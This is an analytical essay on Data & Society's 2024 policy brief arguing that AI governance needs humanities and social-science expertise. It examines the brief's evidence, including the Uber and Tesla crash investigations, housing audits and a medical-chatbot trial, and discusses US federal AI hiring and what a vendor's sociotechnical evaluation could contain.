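# The Data & Society Argument That AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise

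## What the 2024 brief argues and what it asks governments to do

AI governance is the laws, agency rules, technical standards and oversight that governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it relies on technical evaluation, in which someone tests a model's outputs, capabilities or code, and a rule or decision follows from the result. In May 2024 the American research institute Data & Society published *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a short policy brief by Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese against relying on such tests alone. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that governments also need people who can study what happens to AI systems once institutions adopt them, and that such people come mainly from the humanities and social sciences.

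Data & Society is an independent nonprofit. In its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), it says it studies the social implications of data-centric technologies, automation and AI. It submitted that comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that develop or use AI. Oduro, a policy manager at the institute, has a degree in history, according to her Data & Society profile. Kneese has since co-written a brief on data centres, which Data & Society includes in its list of policy work.

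Several federal efforts were under way when the brief came out. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had started a recruitment drive, the National AI Talent Surge. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued a memo on how federal agencies should use AI. NIST had a new US AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. On 15 May, the day Oduro and Kneese published the brief, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators presented a roadmap for AI legislation.

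### The meaning of "sociotechnical"

Oduro and Kneese define "sociotechnical" only briefly, by quoting federal documents, and leave the longer explanation to a companion paper from the same institute and month, Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024). That paper traces the word to a British coal mine. Sociologists who had worked for the military during the Second World War had set up the Tavistock Institute to do research and consulting. One of its earliest clients owned a large mine and had brought in machinery that could cut an enormous face of coal. The machinery should have raised output per worker substantially, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down, and the gains disappeared.

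The Tavistock researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked a narrow tunnel, and the owner paid them by the weight of their coal. The weight gave each team immediate feedback, a source of pride and a reason to compete with other teams. The new machines needed many men at once, and a new measure of productivity combined their output, so nobody could see what his own team had done. Skills that had mattered in the small teams lost their use. The researchers concluded that the owner could not fix the problem by adjusting only the machines or only the men, and they called the combination a "socio-technical system". Chen and Metcalf give no output figures from before or after the Tavistock advice, so the story illustrates a way of looking at a workplace but doesn't show what the owner gained from it.

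A sociotechnical view treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system whose results neither part explains alone. Chen and Metcalf distinguish this from the truism that technology and society affect each other, which still treats them as two separate things that occasionally interact. They also keep a place for purely technical questions, such as whether the code works, whether it runs reliably in the laboratory, and whether it meets the customer's specification. Sociotechnical questions matter most at deployment, when people outside the development team encounter the system.

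The term "sociotechnical" is now used well beyond the study of mining, where it began. Management scholars used the idea to fit software to how a workplace is organised. The Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker studied why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not, and found that ideas about what women should do played a surprisingly large part. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science policy, wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future around which nations organise their policies.

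### The argument in steps

Oduro and Kneese do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. How an AI system performs, and whom it helps or harms, depends on its technical design, on social practices and norms, on the setting, and on who designed and operates it.
2. Technical assessment captures only part of this, so a system can perform as its makers intended and still fail in use.
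3. Methods from the humanities and social sciences, such as interviews, ethnography (long observation of people in their own setting) and work with affected communities, can capture more of it.
4. Governments that want to govern AI well must therefore use these methods and employ people who have them.

Oduro and Kneese can cite the government for the claim that results depend on more than design, since NIST's framework calls AI systems "inherently sociotechnical in nature". Few readers in Washington would have disputed that starting point. The brief's hiring proposal also follows one that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, made in March 2024. Oduro and Kneese need to show that social research catches failures that technical tests miss, and that a government has to hire social scientists to get that research. Engineers could in principle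 learn to run interviews, and hiring a social scientist would change nothing if the agency never consulted them.

Oduro and Kneese illustrate the failures mainly with cases, such as two crashes of self-driving test vehicles whose operators seldom used the onboard safety functions. Their evidence about social scientists comes from the history of the technology industry. Anthropologists attended the first meetings on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in the 1940s. Xerox's research centre PARC brought social scientists into product development in the late 1970s, and Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Intel employ them today. Oduro and Kneese add that companies often keep such staff in ethics or "responsible AI" teams at the edge of product work, where they face systemic problems with little support. This history is decent evidence that firms find social scientists worth paying for when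 they design products. It is weaker evidence about regulation, where officials have to judge a product that somebody else built.

Oduro and Kneese then describe three fields of use: assessing generative AI, auditing and assessing impacts, and public participation.

Older methods for finding algorithmic harm start from a particular use. If a company sells a tool for screening job applicants, an assessor can list the people it affects and check what happens to them. A general-purpose model has no fixed uses or users, so the assessor cannot make such a list. Oduro and Kneese conclude that strictly technical methods will have difficulty covering these models, and they propose ethnography and user research as a place to start. They cite a University of Washington team whose members recorded their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle ableism in some results. But a few researchers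 recording their own use also cover only a few uses, and the brief gives no method for choosing which uses to study.

Developers who audit their own systems may document only a narrow set of technical concerns, and an assessment that only engineers can understand does little for public accountability. Oduro and Kneese point to the housing audits that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development supported as a model. In those audits, researchers and community organisations exposed discrimination against Black homebuyers and tenants. Oduro and Kneese want similar audits of the algorithms that landlords and lenders now often use in housing approvals. They also see promise in crowdsourced audits, in which users donate their data and researchers search it for discrimination.

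Public participation means giving people who are likely to be affected by a system some influence over its design and deployment, including power over decisions, through focus groups, surveys and repeated rounds of testing. A focus group may improve an agency's evidence, but a share in the decision is a political right, and someone could want the evidence without granting the right. Oduro and Kneese base their case for participation on the civil and human rights at stake, but do not argue it at length.

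### The three recommendations

Oduro and Kneese address the US federal government, though they consider their advice relevant to states, localities and other countries. They ask for the following:

1. Federal hiring under the National AI Talent Surge and the OMB memo "must invest in humanities and social science experts". This includes roles that organise public participation. Some postings should call for purely humanities or social science expertise, with a focus on sociotechnical research, and should not demand technical expertise as well. Chief AI officers, who lead on AI within agencies, can put sociotechnical analysis at the centre of their work.
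2. When agencies buy AI, they should require vendors to incorporate sociotechnical research and evaluation methods, and to demonstrate that they have carried out a sociotechnical evaluation of their systems.
3. Those who develop guidelines and standards for AI assessment, research and development, and policy should include humanities and social science methods and expertise in all of them. Every such effort, "from NIST's US AI Safety Institute to AI auditing to R&D programs", should prioritise these approaches alongside technical ones.

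The request about job postings is the most concrete, because an outsider can check whether an agency has dropped the technical requirement from some of its advertisements. Data & Society also has the clearest interest in this request, since most of its researchers, according to Chen and Metcalf, trained in science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how societies shape science and machines. The demand on vendors could have a wider effect, because Oduro and Kneese expect federal purchasing to spread accountability through the industry. But they do not specify what an adequate sociotechnical evaluation contains, who in the agency judges it, or what happens to a vendor who submits a poor one. They also do not say how many people agencies should hire or what the budget should be.

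Oduro and Kneese write that their brief is "not meant to devalue technical interventions in AI governance", and they do not imply that testing a model's capabilities is useless. They name the US AI Safety Institute only in the recommendation on standards, as one example among several, and make no finding about its work. Their argument does apply to such institutes, however. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the early ones as built around technical professionals.

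### Is the word too vague to guide policy?

An agency that wants to follow this advice has to know what "sociotechnical" means in practice, but *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the word has a settled meaning. In October 2024 the researchers searched three academic databases, found 1,525 articles, and began sorting them by how they use the term. In their preliminary account, some articles use it instrumentally, adding a checklist of social considerations to a finished technical product, which makes it look legitimate or compliant. Others try to change how developers work, for instance through participatory design or audits in context. A third group uses the term to criticise the economic and political interests behind AI. Mehrotra and colleagues call the terminology "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow", but they do not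 count how many articles fall under each use, so the paper does not show how common the instrumental use is.

The meaning of "sociotechnical" also varies in other literature. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* includes work on the risks of a potential superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which is a very different subject from housing audits.

Chen and Metcalf had conceded much of this in 2024. They wrote that official policy sometimes leaves "sociotechnical" undefined and that company laboratories apply it to all sorts of work. Some technologists even use it to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's job, which is the opposite of what the Tavistock researchers meant. Chen and Metcalf argue that the term, properly used, means "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context", not "messy", "ethical" or "woke".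 To help policymakers use the method, they provide three questions, each with a case.

The systems around a technology include the people who operate it. The designers of a machine learning tool for detecting sepsis at Duke University Hospital had planned around physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of operating it and interpreting its outputs, and the tool depended on their adjustments.

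Governments need to ask what problem a technology can actually solve. In 2016, to reduce fraud and waste, Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and makes them log their activities. More accurate tracking would not have helped, because much of an aide's work does not divide into tasks that can be logged, and the aides found the app burdensome and felt that it put them under surveillance.

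OpenAI's effort to stop its GPT-3 model from producing toxic language involved power inequalities. The company needed labelled examples, so it contracted with an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where poorly paid workers read and labelled text about sexual abuse and violence. Users saw less of such material because these workers had to read it.

These questions answer the charge that the word is empty, because an investigator can go to a hospital and find out who operates the tool. The question about power is less neutral, since it directs attention to a particular sort of thing in advance. The institute's policy advice goes well beyond observation. In a one-page companion sheet, Data & Society (2024) recommends prohibiting AI where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", a policy one can reject while accepting the method. The sheet's examples are public benefits decisions and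 the criminal legal system.

Vagueness also matters more for some of the recommendations than for others. A hiring manager can advertise for an anthropologist without defining "sociotechnical", but a contracting officer has to define it to decide whether a vendor's "sociotechnical evaluation" is good enough. The three questions don't include a standard for making that decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is closer to something an official could use, because it treats data sets, models, organisational processes and professional training as separate places to intervene that need different methods and expertise.

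### Reception

Data & Society's policy director, Chen, was the first to use the argument publicly. Two weeks after the brief appeared, he applied it and the explainer to the Senate roadmap in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Chen, 2024). The senators had encouraged committees to consider a risk regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", including specifications such as the amount of computation or the number of model parameters. They also recommended adversarial testing, commercial auditing standards and rewards for people who find bugs. Chen had no objection to these proposals, but he argued that a rule based only on capability will miss some harms, because ordinary technologies can do the same harm as advanced ones, depending on the working conditions and decision-making around them. He also complained that the senators promised innovation in health care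 but paid little attention to the staff who have to make a new tool work. Because Chen works for Data & Society, the article does not show that the argument persuaded anyone else.

The brief appears to have drawn few published responses, and researchers who draw on this pair of papers tend to cite the explainer. Mehrotra and colleagues cite the explainer but not Oduro and Kneese's brief. Feng, Pang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, a proposal for a research workshop, although one of Feng's co-authors, Amy Winecoff, reviewed the brief before publication. Perhaps academics simply need a definition to cite, and the explainer has the fuller one.

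Several official and civil society bodies reached similar conclusions in the same year. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government, said in *Findings and Recommendations: AI Safety* (2024) that safety standards require both technical evaluations and sociotechnical assessments. Data & Society's reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* includes that document and quotes its advice that the US AI Safety Institute treat safety as "an expansive field". The readout of the *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) calls for sociotechnical perspectives in model evaluation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Advancing Sociotechnical Considerations for AI* made a related argument when NIST launched a testing programme on societal impacts. None of this is evidence that the brief influenced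 these bodies. Oduro and Kneese had cited the advisory committee's 2023 report, so the committee had some influence on the brief.

*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, June 2024) emphasizes a shortage of technical expertise instead. It was not a reply to Oduro and Kneese, and governments may well lack both technical and sociotechnical staff. But an agency with money for only one new post would still have to choose, and Oduro and Kneese's brief offers no way to rank the two needs.

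"The expertise exists", Oduro and Kneese wrote, and governments need only bring it in. People with the right training do exist, but it is more doubtful whether they have findings ready for officials to use. Feng and colleagues observed in 2025 that concrete research agendas had yet to emerge, despite growing calls for sociotechnical methods in AI governance. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". If so, a government that hires social scientists is paying for new research and will have to wait for the results. Oduro has since shifted her emphasis too. *Troubling translation* (2025), which she wrote with Marwick and two others, argues from two case studies that researchers cannot simply "translate" their insights for policymakers, and that getting such research into AI governance takes meaningful relationships.

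## Checking the evidence that technical tests are not enough

Oduro and Kneese base much of their case on examples in which technical assessment missed something important. Such an example might show only that human behaviour affects how well an AI system works, or it might also show that social science methods detect problems that benchmarks and code reviews miss. The brief's hiring advice depends on a stronger claim, that governments should employ some people trained only in the humanities or social sciences.

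### Two fatal car crashes

The most dramatic examples are two fatal crashes, which Oduro and Kneese take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that compares the categories of technical safety research with real accidents. Oduro and Kneese write that official investigators found appropriate technical safety measures in both vehicles and attributed the crashes to human operators using them rarely or hesitantly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated the crashes, reached quite different conclusions.

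In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed what the software did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

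The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its own system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it is still hard to call the car's technical safety measures appropriate.

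The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one.

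The error in the brief probably comes from a misread phrase. The NTSB found that Uber could check recordings of its operators' behaviour but "rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe correctly report that managers rarely made these checks, whereas Oduro and Kneese write that the operators rarely used the safety functions. Raji and Dobbe also say that the NTSB focused on a lack of adequate safety measures in both crashes, which is close to the opposite of the brief's summary. They make a smaller mistake in calling Uber's safety culture the official cause, since the NTSB listed it as a contributing factor.

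The other crash, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, involved a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system. Raji and Dobbe argue that Tesla was in effect testing the product on the public, although the car was not a test vehicle in the usual sense. A truck turned left across the road, and the Tesla hit its trailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

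Tesla relied on the driver to watch the road and checked his attention through the steering wheel. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The NTSB judged this an ineffective way of keeping a driver engaged, and criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for. It determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention. Neither Raji and Dobbe nor Oduro and Kneese mention the failure to yield. The investigators also found no indication that the Tesla driver knew a crash was coming, so there is little basis for the idea that he hesitated, or for Raji and Dobbe's description of him as "bewildered and terrified".

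The corrected facts arguably make a better case for a sociotechnical view than the brief's version does. Both companies relied on a person to supervise a machine that rarely needed supervision. Research cited by the NTSB had shown since the 1990s that people do this badly. NTSB board member Christopher Hart wrote, in a statement the chairman joined, that the Tesla crash showed what happens when companies introduce automation "because we can" without enough thought for the human element.

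But the crashes do not show that technical testing would have missed the problem. Uber could have tested its software by having someone push a bicycle across a track, away from any crosswalk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI agents, puts the misclassification and the disabled braking first in its account of the Uber crash and treats weak oversight as having made them worse. Some of the remedies were also technical. The NTSB asked carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is paying attention.

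### Audits of housing discrimination

Social scientists have a stronger claim to the housing audits that Oduro and Kneese hold up as a model for auditing algorithms. The standard method is the paired test:

1. Researchers recruit two testers and give them matching incomes, households and housing needs, so that they differ in race and in as little else as possible.
2. Each tester separately contacts the same landlord or agent about the same advertised home.
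3. Each records what happened, including whether the home was available, what else the agent offered, and on what terms.
4. The researchers compare the records over many pairs, because a difference within one pair may have an innocent explanation, such as another tenant taking the home between the two visits.

The method works because it supplies a comparison that ordinary applicants don't have. A Black applicant who is told that a flat is taken cannot know what the agent told the white applicant an hour later. According to Oduro and Kneese, audits of this kind have played a critical part in enforcing civil rights law. They are the brief's best support for the claim that social science methods detect harms.

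However, the audits tested human agents, and it is not obvious that they are evidence against technical evaluation. A paired test changes one input and compares the outputs, and an engineer might test a tenant-screening algorithm the same way, by submitting thousands of matched applications. Knowledge of society would still help the engineer choose which inputs to vary, since an algorithm that never receives an applicant's race may receive a name or postcode that indicates it.

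The paired test can also miss disparities caused by the factors on which testers are matched, and this limitation matters more for algorithms. Suppose a screening tool weighs credit history heavily, and credit histories differ on average between Black and white applicants. Testers with matching credit histories would get the same answer, so the audit would find nothing even if the tool rejected far more Black applicants in practice. An auditor would need data on real applicants to detect this. The crowdsourced audits that Oduro and Kneese recommend could supply some of that data, though people who volunteer it may differ from those who don't.

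### Two qualitative studies

The University of Washington study of generative AI and accessibility was an autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience. Its advantage is that someone who relies on a tool for months, for their own purposes, can find a failure that no test designer thought of. The "subtle ableism" that the researchers found in some outputs is a plausible example. A short test could easily miss it, because each answer might look acceptable to someone who is not its target.

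One well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that a product works for everyone, but a regulator cannot infer from it how often the failure occurs or whether it affects most disabled users or only a few. Accessibility researchers know what to look for and may notice more than other users would, which helps them find problems but makes their experience a poor basis for estimating how common those problems are. An agency could get more from such a qualitative study by turning its findings into test prompts for a technical evaluation, which would measure how often the failures occur across many models.

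Oduro and Kneese cite Data & Society's own study, *Repairing Innovation* (2020) by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, for a different claim, that sociotechnical research can improve the design of systems. The study examined Duke University Hospital's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It drew attention to the unrecognised "repair" work done by nurses, the tool's intended users, to make the tool function in the hospital. A test of the model would miss this work, because the model's accuracy on past patient records would be the same whether or not the nurses did it.

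The case study of one hospital is good evidence that studying a workplace can reveal how a tool works in practice. To show that the research improved the design, we would also need to know what the developers changed because of it and whether patients did better afterwards. Without a comparison hospital, the study can't separate the effect of the nurses' work from everything else that affects patients.

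### The claim that outcomes "significantly increase"

In the brief's strongest empirical claim, Oduro and Kneese write that early research has shown that positive outcomes "significantly increase" for affected communities, users and developers when AI development and testing include sociotechnical approaches. A reader would expect this claim to rest on a comparison between projects that used such approaches and similar projects that did not, including some measure of how each turned out.

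The endnote lists three works. A handbook chapter by Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum offers the concept of "handoff" as a model for ethical analysis and design, but a conceptual model does not measure outcomes. Safiya Umoja Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* covers how search engines reinforce racism, and Karen Levy's book *Data Driven* covers the surveillance of truck drivers. Both concern technologies that harmed the people subject to them, so they can support the claim that ignoring society does harm. But evidence of harm from existing systems does not show how much better a project does when social researchers take part, or that the developers benefit too.

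Oduro and Kneese also cite Noble's book for the claim that sociotechnical research can reveal discrimination, which it supports much better. Perhaps they meant "significantly" in its everyday sense, but they still assert an increase, and the works they cite are the wrong kinds to establish one. Their claim of an increase is better read as a reasonable hypothesis. The brief gives no estimate of how large the benefit is.

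### A randomised trial of medical advice

Much better evidence that technical tests are not enough appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

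The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
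|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who talked to the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response.

The success rate fell in two stages. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models then suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the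 other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions on matching topics. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They then replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from the human participants. Simulated users are the obvious technical substitute for recruiting people, so this result is perhaps stronger evidence against relying on technical evaluation than the exam scores are.

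The headline gap, from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them, is for naming a condition. The models alone did worse at choosing what to do, which matters more for a patient's safety. They were right in 56.3% of cases, compared with under 44.2% for their users, and with Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant. A purely technical test would have shown that the models were unreliable at this task, but not how little they would help.

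The trial has other limits. Participants acted out written scenarios and were not ill or frightened, and most of the scenarios involved common conditions. The models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will do better with them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses the trial's figures to argue that current models are not ready to triage patients on their own, but it applies the result rather than confirming it. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative.

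The trial suggests that regulators should have products tested with real users before they reach the public. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's supervisors, compared such testing to clinical trials for new medicines in a University of Oxford statement (2026). The trial supports the brief's view that technical assessment is insufficient, at least for products whose value depends on a conversation. It supports ethnography less directly, since the main result came from a controlled experiment with numerical scores, although the researchers had to read transcripts to work out why people failed.

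### Who needs to do this work?

None of this evidence compares teams with different training, so it cannot show that governments need staff trained only in the humanities or social sciences. The strongest findings came from teams with mixed expertise. The NTSB assigned separate groups to human performance, vehicle factors and data recorders when it investigated the Tesla crash. Bean and colleagues came from an internet research institute, medicine, biomedical engineering and technology organisations. The NTSB found that Uber lacked staff with backgrounds in safety management, an established profession distinct from both machine learning and anthropology.

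A more modest argument for the brief's position is that an agency that demanded technical qualifications for every AI post could exclude people able to do work like the sepsis study and the housing audits, and gain little in return. That work required skill in observing or testing people, but no knowledge of how to build a model. The agency could test whether such a rule would lead it to find fewer problems by giving the same system to an all-technical team and a mixed one and comparing the serious faults that each reports.

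## Hiring social scientists and setting terms for vendors

An agency that accepted this argument could start by opening some AI posts to people with no technical training. For posts that involve public participation, Oduro and Kneese cite NIST's advice that "personnel with expertise in participatory practices" should mediate between technical experts and the public.

Even employers who look for sociotechnical researchers tend to want technical skills too. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a study of job postings and interviews, covers 14 postings for researchers on policy, governance and sociotechnical issues. These employers also wanted basic programming, advanced analytics and data visualisation. The requirement is reasonable, because someone who can analyse data can check a vendor's figures as well as interview its users. But it excludes good interviewers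 who never learned to program, the people Oduro and Kneese have in mind.

A sample of federal AI job advertisements would show how many are open to sociologists who cannot program. It is harder to find out whether agencies use social researchers' findings. The best evidence would be a system that an agency changed or dropped because of such findings. Agencies could record these cases in the annual AI use inventories that OMB already requires most of them to publish.

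### The Talent Surge and the dismissals

The National AI Talent Surge was the government's main chance to follow the hiring advice. The White House reported 250 hires by October 2024, according to Frazier (2025) in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, and the task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 experts between September 2024 and September 2025. These totals do not separate social scientists from engineers, so the surge may have hired dozens of social scientists or none. Frazier describes the surge as a response to a lack of data scientists, software engineers and computer scientists.

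Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the chapter on "handoff" that Oduro and Kneese cite, directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office in the Biden White House. Agencies may also have had money to attract other scholars. In February 2024, HR Dive reported that agencies could offer recruits to hard-to-fill AI and "AI-enabling" posts up to 25% of basic pay for each year of a service agreement, for up to four years. OMB's 2025 definition of "AI-enabling" roles includes behavioural and social scientists, so if the personnel office used the term in the same way, a social scientist could have qualified for up to a year's basic pay in bonuses.

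Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (*TIME*, April 2025) reports that most of the surge's recruits lost their jobs within months of President Trump taking office. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of newly recruited technologists when it cut thousands of staff who were on probation or fixed terms. Musk also eliminated 18F, a technology office that had helped the tax authority set up a free filing service. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 AI experts, estimated that about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in government. Many of those who left had been new or on fixed terms, so the cuts are weak evidence of which kinds of expertise the administration valued.

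On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced its 2024 memo on using AI with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo "strongly encouraged" agencies to prioritise technical talent and told them to focus recruitment on people with "demonstrated operational experience in designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". A sociologist who had spent ten years studying hospital software would probably not meet that description. These instructions are close to the opposite of what Oduro and Kneese asked for. Agencies may still hire social scientists, since OMB lists them among the people who contribute to "successful and responsible AI outcomes".

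The chief AI officer's formal role has changed less. The officer must have "significant expertise in AI" and may already be the agency's chief information officer. The duties include overseeing risk and promoting adoption, although MeriTalk reported that an accompanying fact sheet described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In the larger agencies, each officer is vice-chair of a governance board that must include civil rights officials and, when relevant, specialists in customer experience and programme evaluation. An officer who wanted social research could find allies on the board.

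By the second half of 2026 the government was recruiting again, mainly technologists. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, asked agencies to name contacts for a US Tech Force and for fellowships in data science and project management (OPM, 2025). It followed these with NASA Force, for engineers and other technical staff, and in July 2026 with War Force, which ExecutiveGov describes as an effort to bring more technologists into federal service. Agencies' AI strategies mention data science, machine learning engineering, model evaluation, cybersecurity and AI ethics, according to the National Law Review. Of these, AI ethics is the closest to the brief's request.

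Recruitment is also slow, taking an average of 87 days per hire. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) reported that OPM's chief information officer used this figure to argue for AI in hiring. OPM has widened the pool of candidates through skills-based assessments, which could help a capable ethnographer without a computing degree, but only if the agency chose to assess ethnography.

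### Do governments need engineers more?

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) would probably approve of a preference for technical talent. They compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the technical tools available at the time, and found that many rules depended on tools that did not exist or were unreliable. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. But the Commission could not verify that somebody was training a large model, so it depended on the developer's honesty. Governments also required developers to evaluate their models for risks that nobody yet knew how to measure.

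According to Reuel and colleagues, governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn them into precise requirements, and detect violations. Their example is the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, so the software received a low-risk classification and escaped closer scrutiny. Resources and industry pressure also played a part, but an anthropologist probably could not have corrected the classification without an engineer's help.

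Reuel and colleagues add that regulators who lack expertise tend to rely on outsiders. Independent auditors were scarce, and standards bodies drew heavily on the companies the standards would bind. A company has an interest in a weak standard, and a regulator without technical staff may not notice that it is weak.

Their evidence of a shortage is weaker. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while over 65% went to the private sector. These figures come from a 2017 publication and measure where graduates go rather than how many an agency needs. Much auditing work doesn't require a doctorate. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are.

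The two positions are mostly compatible. Reuel and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fix AI's harms and that governance will also need the social sciences and public engagement. Some of the gaps they identify are not purely technical. The EU requires developers to look for bias in their data, but there is no accepted definition of fairness for them to apply, and a better algorithm cannot decide which definition a society should use.

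They do disagree about who should study the effects of AI on people. Reuel and colleagues say that evaluating "real-world impacts" requires technical expertise, and classify methods for measuring "downstream societal impacts" as technical research. Oduro and Kneese would put social scientists at the centre of both. A mixed team seems better than either group alone. In the medical-advice trial, for example, the researchers needed both access to the models and skill in running experiments on people.

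Otherwise the conflict is over posts and money. An agency with one vacancy should consider its task, its existing staff and who is available. A regulator that checks how much computation a developer used needs an engineer. A benefits office that buys a finished chatbot may gain more from someone who can watch claimants use it. Julie Siegel, a former senior OMB official, told Bennett that AI specialists were hard to recruit because everybody wanted them. Social researchers are probably easier to find, and hiring one is better than leaving a post empty for a year.

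### What a vendor could show

Oduro and Kneese don't specify what a vendor's "sociotechnical evaluation" should include, so an agency would have to write its own terms. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted a chatbot to answer questions about disability claims. It could require a user study in which some veterans, including some with disabilities, tried to solve realistic problems with the chatbot while others used the existing website. The vendor would report how many in each group reached the right answer and include transcripts of the failures.

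The department could also ask for an impact assessment that describes who would use the chatbot, how a wrong answer could harm them, and how they could get it corrected. The vendor could meet veterans' groups before settling the design, then list what they asked for, what it changed, and what it refused to change. The list of refusals would be useful because a vendor can easily hold a meeting and ignore what the groups said.

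The cost of the user study depends largely on how rare a failure the agency wants to find. If a problem affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 participants, a study has an 88% chance of encountering a problem that affects one user in ten, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred. The vendor would need about 300 participants for a 95% chance of encountering the rarer problem. These figures assume that the researchers recognise the failure when they see it.

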